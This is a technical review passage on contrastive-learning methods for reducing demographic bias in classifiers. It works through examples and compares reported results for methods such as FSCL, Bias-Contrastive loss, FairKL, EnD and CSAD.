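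In the two-feature example, an encoder that drops the second feature gives the same result as perfect neutralisation, 84.1% accuracy in every group. Retraining the encoder is therefore worth the computation only if it also makes the first feature less noisy. A frozen encoder keeps the noise left by standard training, whereas retraining an encoder so that it can no longer rely on the attribute may push it to extract a clearer signal of the label. If this halved the noise in the first feature, accuracy would rise to 97.7% in every group, which no change to the head could achieve. This may be why Qi and colleagues gained so much more from retraining the whole network than from retraining the head.

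### The supervised contrastive loss on biased data

A *contrastive loss* compares samples with each other. It takes one sample as the *anchor* and rewards the encoder for placing it near some samples, the *positives*, and away from others, the *negatives*. In the supervised version, which Khosla and colleagues proposed in 2020, the positives are all other samples in the batch with the anchor's label. Write s_ij for the cosine similarity between the representations of samples i and j, and P(i) for the positives of anchor i. The loss for that anchor is

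L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [ exp(s_ip/τ) / Σ_q exp(s_iq/τ) ]

where p runs over P(i) and q over every sample in the batch except the anchor. The fraction is large when the positive is more similar to the anchor than the rest of the batch is. The temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest samples dominate.

The attribute doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects which samples form pairs. In the two-feature example, two samples share the attribute 82% of the time if they have the same label and 18% of the time if they don't. An encoder that groups samples by attribute therefore groups most positives correctly.

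An encoder that outputs the sensitive attribute can even have a lower contrastive loss than one that uses the label's own signal. Suppose an encoder may output only +1 or −1. If it outputs the sign of the first feature, which carries the label's signal, it matches the label 84.1% of the time, and the average similarity between two samples with the same label is 0.47. If it outputs the attribute, it matches the label 90% of the time, and the average similarity is 0.64. Both encoders assign half of a large batch to each output, so the denominators in the loss are equal and the higher similarity gives the attribute encoder the lower loss.

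In *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) state a general theorem for data with m labels and m attribute values, where each label has its own dominant attribute value, at least m² times as common as any other. They conclude that learning the attribute always lowers the loss on such data.

The "always" in this claim is too strong. In Park and colleagues' proof, given in an appendix, learning the attribute raises the similarity of same-attribute pairs and lowers that of other pairs at about the same rate, regardless of the label. But if the representation already encodes the label perfectly, all samples with the same label have a similarity of 1, and encoding the attribute as well can only reduce that similarity. As with the least-squares head, learning the attribute helps because the label is hard to encode.

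The experimental results are also mixed. On five of six CelebA tasks with one target and one attribute, Park and colleagues found a larger equalised-odds gap with the supervised contrastive loss than with standard training. On three tasks that combined several targets or attributes, the contrastive loss had the smaller gap. The contrastive loss doesn't remove bias, but it isn't consistently worse than standard training either.

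### How each remedy chooses its pairs

The *Bias-Contrastive loss* of Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, keeps the formula but changes the positives to samples with the same label and a different attribute:

P(i) = {j : y_j = y_i and a_j ≠ a_i}

All other samples stay in the denominator, including those that share both label and attribute with the anchor. The loss therefore pushes high-earning men away from each other, which doesn't help classification. Hong and Yang add the ordinary classification loss and train on both losses at once to keep samples of the same class together.

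Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, compute the supervised contrastive loss twice, once with the label defining the positives and once with the attribute, and subtract the second from the first:

L = α L_classification + β (L_label − L_attribute)

Both contrastive terms have the same denominator, so it cancels. What remains for each anchor is

(1/τ) × (average similarity to samples with the same attribute − average similarity to samples with the same label)

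The method pulls the anchor towards samples with the same label and pushes it away from samples with the same sensitive attribute. For a sample that shares both, the pull and push oppose each other, and they cancel completely if the batch has as many samples with the anchor's label as with its attribute.

Park and colleagues' *Fair Supervised Contrastive Loss* (FSCL) keeps all samples with the same label as positives and restricts the negatives to samples with a different label and the same attribute:

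L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [ exp(s_ip/τ) / Σ_n exp(s_in/τ) ], with n running over {n : y_n ≠ y_i and a_n = a_i}

A high-earning man now has only low-earning men as negatives. Gender can't help the encoder tell him apart from them, and encoding it makes it harder to bring him closer to high-earning women.

A second version, FSCL+, also corrects for group size. It averages the loss within each group of anchors before adding the groups together. For each anchor, it also averages separately over positives that share the anchor's sensitive attribute and positives that don't. Without this averaging, the largest groups contribute most of the loss and form tighter clusters than the small groups.

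The table is based on a batch with one person from each group and a high-earning man as the anchor. Real batches contain more people from his group, and image methods add a second random crop of each photograph, so the table also has a column for these.

| Loss | Same group as anchor | High-earning woman | Low-earning man | Low-earning woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | positive | positive | negative | negative |
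| Bias-Contrastive | negative | positive | negative | negative |
| Shen and colleagues | forces oppose | positive | negative | no effect |
| FSCL | positive | positive | negative | no effect |

### A batch worked by hand

Without noise, the two-feature encoder represents the high-earning man as (1, 3), the high-earning woman as (1, −3), the low-earning man as (−1, 3) and the low-earning woman as (−1, −3). Each vector has length √10. If the high-earning man is the anchor, his cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8 to the high-earning woman, 0.8 to the low-earning man and −1 to the low-earning woman. The encoder therefore places him closest to the low-earning man, who shares his sex but not his income label.

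At τ = 1, the supervised contrastive loss is

−log [ e^(−0.8) / (e^(−0.8) + e^(0.8) + e^(−1)) ] = −log (0.449/3.043) = 1.91

By symmetry, the loss is the same for the other three anchors. An encoder that gave everyone the same vector would have a loss of log 3 = 1.10, and one that encoded only the label would have a loss of 0.24. So in this balanced batch, even the ordinary loss penalises features dominated by gender.

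The Bias-Contrastive loss has the same value here because no one else shares the anchor's group. FSCL and the contrastive part of Shen and colleagues' loss both reduce to 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6. Both fall to −2 if the encoder represents only the label.

The losses differ when the batch is biased. For example, a batch of 20 people might contain nine high-earning men, nine low-earning women, one high-earning woman and one low-earning man. The averages over all 20 anchors are below, and only values in the same row are comparable.

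| Loss | Two-feature encoder | Same vector for everyone | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 2.67 | 2.94 | 2.34 |
| Bias-Contrastive | 4.11 | 2.94 | 2.34 |
| Shen and colleagues (contrastive part) | 0.32 | 0 | −0.40 |
| FSCL | 0.38 | 0.22 | −1.78 |

In the unbalanced batch, the supervised contrastive loss is lower for gender-dominated features than for features that carry no information, although it was higher in the balanced batch. The other three losses are higher for gender-dominated features in both batches. All four are lowest for an encoder that captures only the label, but no such encoder is available when the data are noisy, and minimising the ordinary loss can then produce features that encode the attribute.

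In the calculation, balancing the batch was enough to make the ordinary loss penalise encoding the attribute. As with mixup, balancing may therefore explain part of any success these methods have.

### Results on digits and faces

Hong and Yang tested the widest range of bias. In their first data set, the background colour of an image matches the digit in 90% to 99.9% of the training samples. They also used CelebA and UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 face photographs, from which they removed images until 90% of the samples followed the correlation. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, on test data without the correlation. Its middle column shows results for a method that uses one encoder with a separate output layer for each attribute value and combines these layers at test time.

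| Target and bias attribute | Standard training | Separate output layers | Bias-Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, colour (99.9% match) | 11.8% | 15.7% | 94.5% |
| Digit, colour (99% match) | 90.8% | 96.9% | 97.7% |
| Blond hair, gender | 79.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Heavy makeup, gender | 76.0% | 74.3% | 77.5% |
| Gender, race | 87.4% | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| Gender, age | 72.3% | 75.6% | 75.7% |

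When 99.9% of the colours match, standard training is barely better than guessing among ten digits, while accuracy with the Bias-Contrastive loss is only about four points lower than when 90% match.

On faces, the advantage over separate output layers mostly disappears. That method doesn't choose pairs, yet it is slightly better on blond hair and practically equal on age. The 1.5-point gain on heavy makeup is fragile because CelebA's test set has only 22 men with heavy makeup, which is why Park and colleagues left that task out. If the four groups count equally, reclassifying one of those men changes the result by more than a point.

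Hong and Yang also proposed the Bias-Balanced loss, which corrects the classification loss for how often each label occurs with each attribute value. It did better than the contrastive loss on hair and age, and combining the two gave the best accuracy on all four face tasks.

Park and colleagues test more cleanly whether good features are enough. They trained a ResNet-18 encoder contrastively for 100 passes through the data, froze it, and then trained a small classifier on its features with the ordinary loss on the same biased data. Because they did nothing to correct bias in the classifier, any improvement must come from the features. Their equalised-odds gap averages absolute differences. Each cell gives that gap in points and then the accuracy, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

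| Method | Attractive | Big nose | Bags under eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.8 / 79.6% | 17.6 / 84.0% | 15.0 / 83.9% |
| Adversarial training | 24.9 / 77.2% | 14.0 / 82.5% | 6.7 / 81.9% |
| Supervised contrastive | 30.5 / 80.5% | 20.7 / 84.6% | 20.8 / 84.3% |
| FSCL | 11.5 / 79.1% | 7.0 / 82.1% | 3.8 / 82.7% |
| FSCL+ | 6.5 / 79.1% | 4.7 / 82.9% | 3.0 / 83.4% |

FSCL removes most of the gap without any group weights, which is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters by itself. Adding the weights reduces it further without lowering accuracy. Balancing the data with artificial photographs only reduced a standard classifier's gap on attractiveness from 27.8 to 24.1, while FSCL+ with the same photographs had a gap of 4.2.

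The gains are smaller when the sensitive attribute is age. On attractiveness, the gap falls from 16.8 points with standard training to 12.4 with FSCL+.

Park and colleagues also compared FSCL+ with group DRO, which trains for the group with the highest loss. Group DRO with early stopping had an even smaller gap on attractiveness, 4.0 points, but its accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 79.1% for FSCL+. The two versions with strong regularisation had gaps of 8.0 and 8.7 points and accuracies of about 77% and 76%.

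The features lose their fairness with further training. When Park and colleagues unfroze the FSCL+ encoder in the second stage and trained it with the classification loss plus an adversary, the gap rose from 6.5 back up to 20.5 points, about the same as when they started from an ordinary contrastive encoder (20.0). This matters to anyone who plans to adapt a "fair" encoder to a new task.

None of these results shows that the encoder has to change, though. To test this, someone would need to keep the ordinary contrastive encoder, with its 30.5-point gap, and retrain only the head on neutralised or balanced data. Park and colleagues didn't compare FSCL with a head corrected this way, or with the losses from Hong and Yang or from Shen and colleagues.

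### Results on text, and the trouble with many classes

Shen and colleagues worked mainly on text. Their encoder has only two layers of 300 units on top of a frozen pretrained network, so it is close to a flexible head in the previous section's sense. The main data set has 100,000 tweets. The task is to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the sensitive attribute is whether it is written in African American or Standard American English. Label and attribute match in 80% of the training tweets, but all four combinations of the two are equally common in the test set.

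The table compares standard training with their method, and each cell gives the result for standard training first. The gap is the root mean square, over classes, of the difference in true-positive rates. The last column shows how accurately a linear probe predicts the sensitive attribute.

| Task | Accuracy | True-positive gap | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 72.1% → 75.8% | 40.2 → 13.9 | 85.8% → 55.8% |
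| Hate speech, author's age | 85.0% → 83.6% | 18.0 → 13.5 | 62.7% → 52.8% |
| 28 professions, gender | 82.2% → 81.7% | 16.7 → 16.8 | 99.2% → 75.2% |
| Nurse or surgeon, gender | 96.6% → 94.6% | 16.7 → 4.9 | 99.1% → 85.6% |
| 12 activities in photographs, gender | 59.0% → 57.1% | 11.8 → 10.4 | 72.8% → 64.4% |

On sentiment, the method beat both adversarial training (a gap of 30.6) and projecting the attribute out of the features (a gap of 36.8), and it was the most accurate of the four methods. It took 1.5 times as long as standard training, while adversarial training took 6.5 times as long.

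With 28 professions, the method made no difference to the gap, even though the probe detected much less gender information in the features. Shen and colleagues suspect that the number of classes is the cause, because the method worked well when they kept only nurses and surgeons. They suggest that many classes are harder to separate, which leaves the examples in each class scattered.

The cancelled denominator is a more specific explanation. The contrastive part of the loss rewards similarity within a class and penalises the average similarity among people with the same attribute. An encoder can satisfy both terms by putting half of the professions at one point and the other half at the opposite point. This is the ideal solution for two classes, but with 28 it merges 14 professions at each point, and the contrastive part does not penalise that.

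Another version of the method trains the encoder on only the contrastive part of the loss and fits a classifier afterwards. This version did about as well as joint training on the two-class tasks, but its accuracy on the 28 professions fell to 56.6%. So when there are many classes, the encoder depends mostly on the ordinary classification loss to separate them, and that is the loss that leads it to learn the sensitive attribute.

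### FairContrast on tabular data

Most contrastive methods for fairness were designed for images or text. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to tabular datasets such as Adult. As its positive, each high-earning man gets a random high-earning woman, while everyone else gets a random person from their own group. The loss is the usual supervised contrastive loss plus the classification loss. A second version treats everyone except the partner as a negative.

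The reported parity gap on Adult is 2.6 points with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 18.6 points and 84.5% for a plain network. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with age as the sensitive attribute, the gap falls from 31.3 points to 1.0 and accuracy from 78.5% to 78%. On health records, the gap falls from 64.7 points to 41.4, also with hardly any loss of accuracy. A common alternative, copying each person with the gender column flipped, only reduced the gap on Adult to 16.4 points.

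These are very good figures, but they concern demographic parity alone. Tayebi and colleagues motivate their pairing by equality of opportunity, which means equal true-positive rates, and the identity from the first section shows that the two goals conflict on Adult. Suppose men and women have the same false-positive rate, and the true-positive rate for women is a modest 50 points above it. A parity gap of 2.6 points then requires a true-positive rate at least 23 points higher for women than for men. So FairContrast, like DRAlign, probably creates a new gap in opportunity.

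The theory behind FairContrast has a sign error. Let π be the share of pairs that cross the attribute. Tayebi and colleagues derive that, up to a constant, the loss equals

−(information about the label) − (1 − π) × (information about the attribute beyond the label)

Minimising the contrastive loss rewards the encoder for keeping information about both income and gender, but the paper's theorem concludes that training suppresses the gender information. The derivation makes more sense than the conclusion, because a pair of low-earning women does not reward the encoder for discarding gender. Raising the proportion of cross-gender pairs, π, weakens the reward for encoding gender, but even at π = 1 the reward only drops to zero and never becomes a penalty.

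FairContrast's success also doesn't show that its pairing is better than the older ones. Its baselines are general contrastive methods for tabular data and other kinds of fairness methods. They don't include Hong and Yang's loss, Shen and colleagues' loss or FSCL, although Tayebi and colleagues cite the first two.

### SHaSaM and the search for hard samples

Majee and Iyer (2026), in *SHASAM*, start from the same pairs as FSCL but pick the most informative ones. For each training step, their method SHaSaM chooses a label and an attribute value at random, say high-earning men, and selects three sets of 16 samples:

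- anchors from that group, chosen to be as varied as possible;
- hard positives, with the same label and a different attribute, that are as unlike the anchors as possible;
- hard negatives, with a different label and the same attribute, that are as similar to the anchors as possible.

The loss also works on sets instead of pairs. In the version that performed best, each sample i in the batch contributes

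max( min(similarity to nearest anchor, similarity to nearest negative) − similarity to nearest positive, 0 )

A sample therefore adds to the loss only if an anchor and a negative are both closer to it than any positive is. In the batch worked by hand, the anchor is the high-earning man, the positive is the high-earning woman and the negative is the low-earning man. The three contributions are 1.6, 0 and 1.8, but all three are zero with features that encode only the label.

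On CelebA, with attractiveness as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute, SHaSaM has a gap of 5.5 points and 81.3% accuracy, compared with 6.5 points and 79.1% for FSCL+. It matches or beats FSCL+ in both gap and accuracy on all eight combinations of target and sensitive attribute that Majee and Iyer report with ResNet-18.

However, the two methods weren't compared under equal conditions. Majee and Iyer mark the FSCL+ results as their own reimplementation, but every mean and standard deviation matches to the decimal what Park and colleagues published four years earlier. Independent runs would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so the numbers look copied. SHaSaM also trained with a learning rate of 0.4 instead of 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.1, and a different batch size and number of epochs.

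Majee and Iyer's test of the separate components comes closer to a fair comparison. Each cell gives the equalised-odds gap and the accuracy for predicting attractiveness, and the FSCL rows use the group weights.

| Selection of samples | Loss | Attribute: gender | Attribute: age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Supervised contrastive | 30.5 / 80.5% | 21.7 / 80.1% |
| Mined | Supervised contrastive | 24.6 / 81.5% | 14.3 / 81.0% |
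| Random | FSCL+ | 6.5 / 79.1% | 12.4 / 79.1% |
| Mined | FSCL+ | 5.9 / 79.0% | 9.9 / 79.3% |
| Random | SHaSaM | 5.7 / 80.3% | 9.0 / 79.4% |
| Mined | SHaSaM | 5.6 / 81.3% | 9.9 / 79.6% |

With the same mined samples, SHaSaM's loss is no fairer than FSCL+ on age and only 0.3 points fairer on gender, which is within the variation between runs. It is more accurate, by 2.3 points on gender and 0.3 on age. Mining hardly improves the fairness of SHaSaM's own loss, and on age random samples gave the smaller fairness gap. Mining also takes time, which offsets some of the time saved by needing fewer passes through the data.

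The table is more useful for the older question of how choosing pairs compares with balancing batches. The mined batches contain equal numbers of anchors, positives and negatives, so they are far less biased than random ones. With the ordinary supervised contrastive loss, they still leave a gap of 24.6 points on gender, about four times the gap of FSCL+ on random batches. On this task, at least, balancing the batches doesn't replace choosing good pairs.

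### Too few bias-conflicting samples

All these methods depend on samples that go against the correlation, and biased data has few of them. If 99.9% of the samples are bias-aligned, 88% of random batches of 128 contain no bias-conflicting sample. In such a batch, the Bias-Contrastive loss has no positives. FSCL is affected even more, because it needs bias-conflicting samples as negatives too. In a batch of only high-earning men and low-earning women, no sample has a negative, so the loss is undefined.

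Park and colleagues did not test such extremes. The larger groups were at most four times the size of the smaller ones in their UTKFace experiments, and five times in a test with light and dark cats and dogs. In the CelebA training set, about 68% of the women and 28% of the men are labelled "attractive", and even the smallest group has 19,014 photographs. Hong and Yang's digit experiments are the only test here of training with almost no bias-conflicting samples.

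Hong and Yang deal with the shortage by drawing a separate batch for the contrastive loss, selecting each sample with probability proportional to 1/p(a|y), up to a limit. In the two-feature example, the raw weights are 1/0.9 = 1.11 for bias-aligned samples and 1/0.1 = 10 for bias-conflicting ones, which would balance the batch completely. If the limit is three times the smallest weight, bias-conflicting samples make up 25% of the batch instead of 10%. Their main comparisons don't include the ordinary contrastive loss on the same oversampled batches, so the sampling may account for much of the 94.5% result on digits.

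The group weights in FSCL+ help less, because they make a lone high-earning woman count for more but have no effect when the batch contains none. SHaSaM avoids empty sets by drawing a fixed number of each kind from a random fifth of the training data, and FairContrast picks a partner for every high-earning man. FairKL, the subject of the next section, matches distances between groups instead of choosing pairs.

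All the sampling remedies reuse the same few bias-conflicting samples. *Learning Debiased Representations via Conditional Attribute Interpolation* (2023) points out that having so few gives uncertain representations, which limits how much those samples can help. At 99.9%, a training set of 60,000 digit images has about six bias-conflicting examples of each digit, and that was enough. Faces vary far more than digits, so an encoder would learn very little about high-earning women in general from six photographs.

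## Matching distances between groups instead of choosing pairs

The methods in the previous section change which samples count as positives and negatives. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) keeps all the pairs and adds a penalty, FairKL, that compares an anchor's distances to samples that share its sensitive attribute with its distances to samples that don't. If gender doesn't influence where the encoder places people, a high-earning man should be about as far from other high-earning men as from high-earning women.

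Barbano and colleagues call these two kinds of sample bias-aligned and bias-conflicting. Those terms usually describe whether a sample follows the correlation in the data, so "same-attribute" and "different-attribute" are clearer here.

### A contrastive loss with a margin

FairKL needs a loss that separates the classes, and Barbano and colleagues derive one from a simple requirement. Every negative n should be less similar to the anchor than a positive p is, by at least a margin ε:

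s_n − s_p ≤ −ε, for every negative n

The largest of −ε and all the differences s_n − s_p measures how badly the encoder violates this. It equals −ε when every negative is far enough away and is higher otherwise. A maximum is awkward to optimise, so they replace it with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

log( exp(−ε) + Σ_n exp(s_n − s_p) ) = −log [ exp(s_p) / (exp(s_p − ε) + Σ_n exp(s_n)) ]

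Adding this up over all positives gives the loss, which they call ε-SupInfoNCE.

With ε = 0, Barbano and colleagues' loss is almost the supervised contrastive loss, except that the latter also includes the other positives in its denominator. They show that this implicitly requires all positives to be equally similar to the anchor. They suspect that on biased data the encoder mostly pulls together positives with the same attribute, because that is easier. On digits with coloured backgrounds, where the colour matches the digit 99.9% of the time, accuracy was 33.2% with their loss and 24.4% with the supervised contrastive loss plus a margin. At weaker correlations the two were about equal.

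### Why a low loss does not rule out bias

Suppose an encoder represents each person as (y, 0.3a), scaled to length 1, with no noise. A high-earning man then has a similarity of 1 to other high-earning men, 0.83 to high-earning women, −0.83 to low-earning men and −1 to low-earning women. Every positive is more similar to him than every negative by at least 1.67, so the encoder satisfies a margin of 0.5. But within each income group, the men are still more similar to him than the women are, so the order of the similarities reveals everyone's gender.

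Barbano and colleagues define bias by an ordering in which same-attribute positives are closest, followed by different-attribute positives, same-attribute negatives and different-attribute negatives. The margin only concerns the gap between different-attribute positives and same-attribute negatives.

### The FairKL penalty

The strictest remedy would require all positives to be the same distance from the anchor as each other, and likewise for the negatives. Barbano and colleagues consider this too strict and match the distributions of the distances instead. They measure distance as the squared Euclidean distance between unit-length representations, which equals 2 − 2s.

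The first-moment form only matches the averages. Write μ and σ² for the mean and variance of the distances to same-attribute positives, and μ′ and σ′² for those to different-attribute positives. The condition is

μ − μ′ = 0

with a matching condition for the negatives. This achieves more than it may seem to. An anchor's average similarity to a group is its dot product with the group's average representation. If the condition holds for every anchor with a given label, whichever attribute value it has, the average representations of the two groups must coincide. A least-squares probe then can't predict the attribute among people with that label.

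The groups can still differ in how spread out they are. The full penalty treats both sets of distances as normally distributed and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

R = ½ [ (σ² + (μ − μ′)²)/σ′² − log(σ²/σ′²) − 1 ]

Take these two sets of distances from one anchor:

- same attribute: 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 (mean 1, variance 0.01)
- different attribute: 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 (mean 1, variance 0.25)

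The first-moment condition holds exactly, although anyone who knows a sample's distance can tell which set it came from. The full penalty is ½(0.04 + 3.22 − 1) = 1.13. Swapping the two sets raises it to 10.4 because the penalty isn't symmetric.

The penalty measures only differences in mean and variance. If the first set were 0.29, 1, 1 and 1.71, it would have the same mean and variance as the second (up to rounding), and the penalty would be zero. In practice, including the variance helps modestly. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each class usually has a particular distortion, the full penalty raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points over the first-moment form. On a set of faces where age correlates with gender, it raised accuracy by about three points.

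The shortage of bias-conflicting samples also affects FairKL. The formula fails when a batch has only one such sample, because the penalty divides by the variance of the distances, and the variance of a single distance is zero. Barbano and colleagues also mention a simpler penalty, (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)², which avoids that division.

### EnD

FairKL grew out of an earlier method by some of the same people. Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, add two terms to the ordinary classification loss, both computed from cosine similarities:

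- The *disentangling* term is the average absolute similarity between samples with the same attribute, whatever their label. Minimising it turns these samples towards right angles.
- The *entangling* term is 1 minus the average similarity between samples with the same label and different attributes. Minimising it pulls them together.

The entangling term uses the same positives as Hong and Yang's Bias-Contrastive loss, and it seems to account for most of the improvement in accuracy. With a 99.7% match between digit and colour, Tartaglione and colleagues report 33.4% accuracy for standard training, 45.7% with the disentangling term alone, 75.4% with the entangling term alone and 83.7% with both.

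The four-person batch from the previous section suggests why. For the gender-dominated features, the disentangling term is 0.9 and the entangling term is 1.8. For features that encode only the label, with high and low earners at opposite points, the terms are 1 and 0. The disentangling term is slightly worse for the label-only features because it takes the absolute value, which treats opposite vectors like identical ones. Like the Bias-Contrastive loss, it also pushes apart people who share both label and attribute.

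EnD resembles FairKL's first-moment form less closely than Barbano and colleagues argue. They say it amounts to that form, with no control over the variance. However, FairKL's penalty is smallest when the two averages are equal, whereas EnD keeps rewarding lower same-attribute similarity and higher different-attribute similarity beyond that point.

*Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (Nicollier, Pic and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the disentangling term is at its minimum, every attribute group has the same matrix of average squares and products of features. The groups can still differ in other ways. In two dimensions, for example, half the men could be at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), while half the women are at (0.71, 0.71) and half at (−0.71, 0.71). The term is then at its minimum, but gender can still be predicted perfectly from the features.

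Their own method, UOW, matches the whole distribution of each attribute group to a common target, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. If the match is exact, the representation is independent of the attribute. Unlike FairKL, UOW doesn't match the distributions separately for each label, so it aims at demographic parity, which lowers accuracy when the base rates differ between groups.

On CelebA, with attractiveness as the target and gender as the attribute, UOW's matching by group reduced the equalised-odds gap from 31.4 points to 6.5 but also lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 75.7%, compared with the same training without it. A version of EnD without target labels had a gap of 6.0 points but only 63.8% accuracy. When the target was a big nose, that version's gap was 0.1 points and its accuracy didn't vary between runs, which suggests that the classifier gave everyone the same answer.

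### Cross-sample mutual information

Instead of choosing which moments to match, we can train a network to find any dependence. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called CSAD. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

CSAD splits the encoder's output into target features and bias features, using two small networks. A third network, M, takes the target features of one sample and the bias features of another and learns to give a high score if the two samples have a similar attribute and a low score otherwise. Its training objective, which M maximises, is

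I = −log(1 + average of e^(−M) over similar pairs) − log(1 + average of e^M over other pairs)

If M can't distinguish the pairs, its best output is always 0, which gives I = −2 log 2 ≈ −1.39. If it separates them perfectly, I approaches 0. The encoder trains to minimise I while still predicting the label. Earlier methods compared each sample's features only with its own attribute. Zhu and colleagues object that this could remove the link between a digit and its exact shade of red but leave the link to pink and other similar shades.

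In principle, M can detect differences that FairKL's two moments miss. But a low value of I may only mean that M is weak. M also needs a lot of training (ten updates for every update of the encoder, plus ten for the bias features), whereas FairKL needs no extra network.

Zhu and colleagues vary how much the colour differs among images of the same digit, rather than how many of those images have the digit's usual colour. In the most biased setting, accuracy is 94.3% with CSAD, 86.4% with the best earlier method and 47.6% with standard training. In the least biased setting, the figures are 98.5%, 98.2% and 87.0%. On Adult, CSAD reduces the gap between men and women from 18.2 points to 6.5, but also lowers balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 80.4%.

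EnD and CSAD share several tests on faces. In the training sets for the last two rows, age group and gender are perfectly correlated. In one set, the women are under 30 and the men are 40 or older, and in the other the ages are reversed. Each model is tested on the set it was not trained on.

| Test | Standard training | EnD | CSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, all groups | 70.3% | 91.2% | 89.4% |
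| Blond hair, bias-conflicting | 52.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Heavy makeup, all groups | 62.0% | 75.9% | 67.9% |
| Heavy makeup, bias-conflicting | 33.8% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| Gender, trained on young women and older men | 59.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Gender, trained on older women and young men | 57.8% | 69.4% | 68.1% |

Neither method is clearly better. If age is recorded only as young or old, FairKL can't match positives in the last two rows, because nobody there has a positive with a different attribute value. EnD's entangling term fails for the same reason, but its disentangling term still applies.

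### Results by strength of correlation

Barbano and colleagues report the following accuracies on digits with coloured backgrounds, using test images in which colour and digit are uncorrelated. The column headings show how often colour and digit match in training.

| Method | 99% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8% | 79.5% | 62.5% | 11.8% |
| Margin loss alone | 91.2% | 83.7% | 73.9% | 33.2% |
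| EnD | 94.8% | 94.0% | 82.7% | 59.5% |
| Bias-Balanced loss | 96.3% | 93.9% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Bias-Contrastive loss (rerun) | 97.7% | 96.0% | 90.5% | 15.1% |
| FairKL with the classification loss | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 79.9% |
| FairKL with the margin loss | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 90.5% |

FairKL's advantage is small at 99% correlation and grows as the correlation increases. The margin loss adds little without FairKL, but at 99.9% correlation, using both is more than ten points better than using FairKL with the ordinary classification loss.

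The most surprising figure is the 15.1% for the Bias-Contrastive loss, which reached 94.5% in Hong and Yang's own experiments. Barbano and colleagues left out two parts of the method when they reran it, the oversampling of bias-conflicting images and random changes to the images' colours. Changing the colours helps when colour is the bias, but it's probably the smaller factor. It raised the accuracy of FLAC, a related method that matches similarities without recorded attributes, from 89.4% to 94.1%, according to Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *FLAC*. So most of Hong and Yang's result at 99.9% seems to depend on the oversampling. Sarridis and colleagues also list Hong and Yang's two losses combined, with colour changes, at 94.0%, which is better than FairKL without colour changes.

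FairKL helps much less on photographs than on digits. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% bias-conflicting samples, it reaches 33.3% accuracy, compared with 23.1% for standard training. On digits with the same strength of correlation, it reaches 97.0%. With 5% bias-conflicting samples, its accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is 50.7%, slightly below the 51.1% of another method that recombines features and doesn't need the recorded attribute.

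The results are also sensitive to the weight α on the margin loss. At 99.9%, with the penalty's weight at 0.5, accuracy is 89.6% for α = 0.01 but only 31.6% for α = 0.1. At 99%, α = 0.1 works better. The right value would be hard to find with only biased data to tune on.

### Shrinking a feature does not remove it

All these distance penalties have a possible loophole. An encoder can reduce the distance between groups by scaling down the attribute's feature, without removing any information.

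Suppose the second feature in the two-feature example is c·a, where c starts at 3. For two random people with the same label, the squared distance has a mean of 2 if they share the attribute and 2 + 4c² if they don't, with a variance of 8 in both cases. FairKL's penalty on the pooled distances is then c⁴. Shrinking the feature from 3a to 0.3a cuts the distance between the groups from 6 to 0.6 and the penalty from 81 to 0.0081. The penalty's slope falls a thousandfold, so the penalty does little to shrink the feature further.

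A least-squares head on the new features solves

2w₁ + 0.24w₂ = 1

0.24w₁ + 0.09w₂ = 0.24

which gives w₁ = 0.265 and w₂ = 1.96. The second weight is ten times what it was, the attribute still enters the score with a weight of 0.588, and the head makes the same decision about every person as before.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes the same effect in another setting. As an unwanted feature shrinks towards zero, the least-squares weight on it grows without limit, and the result changes only when the feature is exactly zero. The paper proposes fixing the head in advance and training only the encoder, so that the head can't compensate. The objection also applies to penalties on the distance between group averages, such as the one in BiasFlow, which a later section covers.

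The objection holds exactly for a linear head with no penalty on its weights, trained until it reaches the minimum. Other heads behave differently. The table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting samples, where a head that ignores the attribute gets 84.1%. *Ridge* regression adds a multiple of w₁² + w₂² to the squared error.

| Head | Second feature 3a | Second feature 0.3a |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 11.1% | 11.1% |
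| Least squares, representations scaled to length 1 | 23.4% | 69.4% |
| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | 8.5% | 65.6% |
| Ridge, penalty 1 | 0.8% | 80.5% |
| Ridge, penalty 1, features standardised first | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Normalising to unit length, as FairKL and EnD do, stops the encoder from satisfying the penalty by shrinking the whole representation, but the encoder can still shrink one feature relative to the others. Dividing a representation by its length never changes the sign of a linear score, so the head can still make the same decisions as before. Least squares gives a better head here only because the lengths vary a lot from person to person, so dividing by them blurs the second feature. With many features, the lengths may vary much less, so normalisation would help less.

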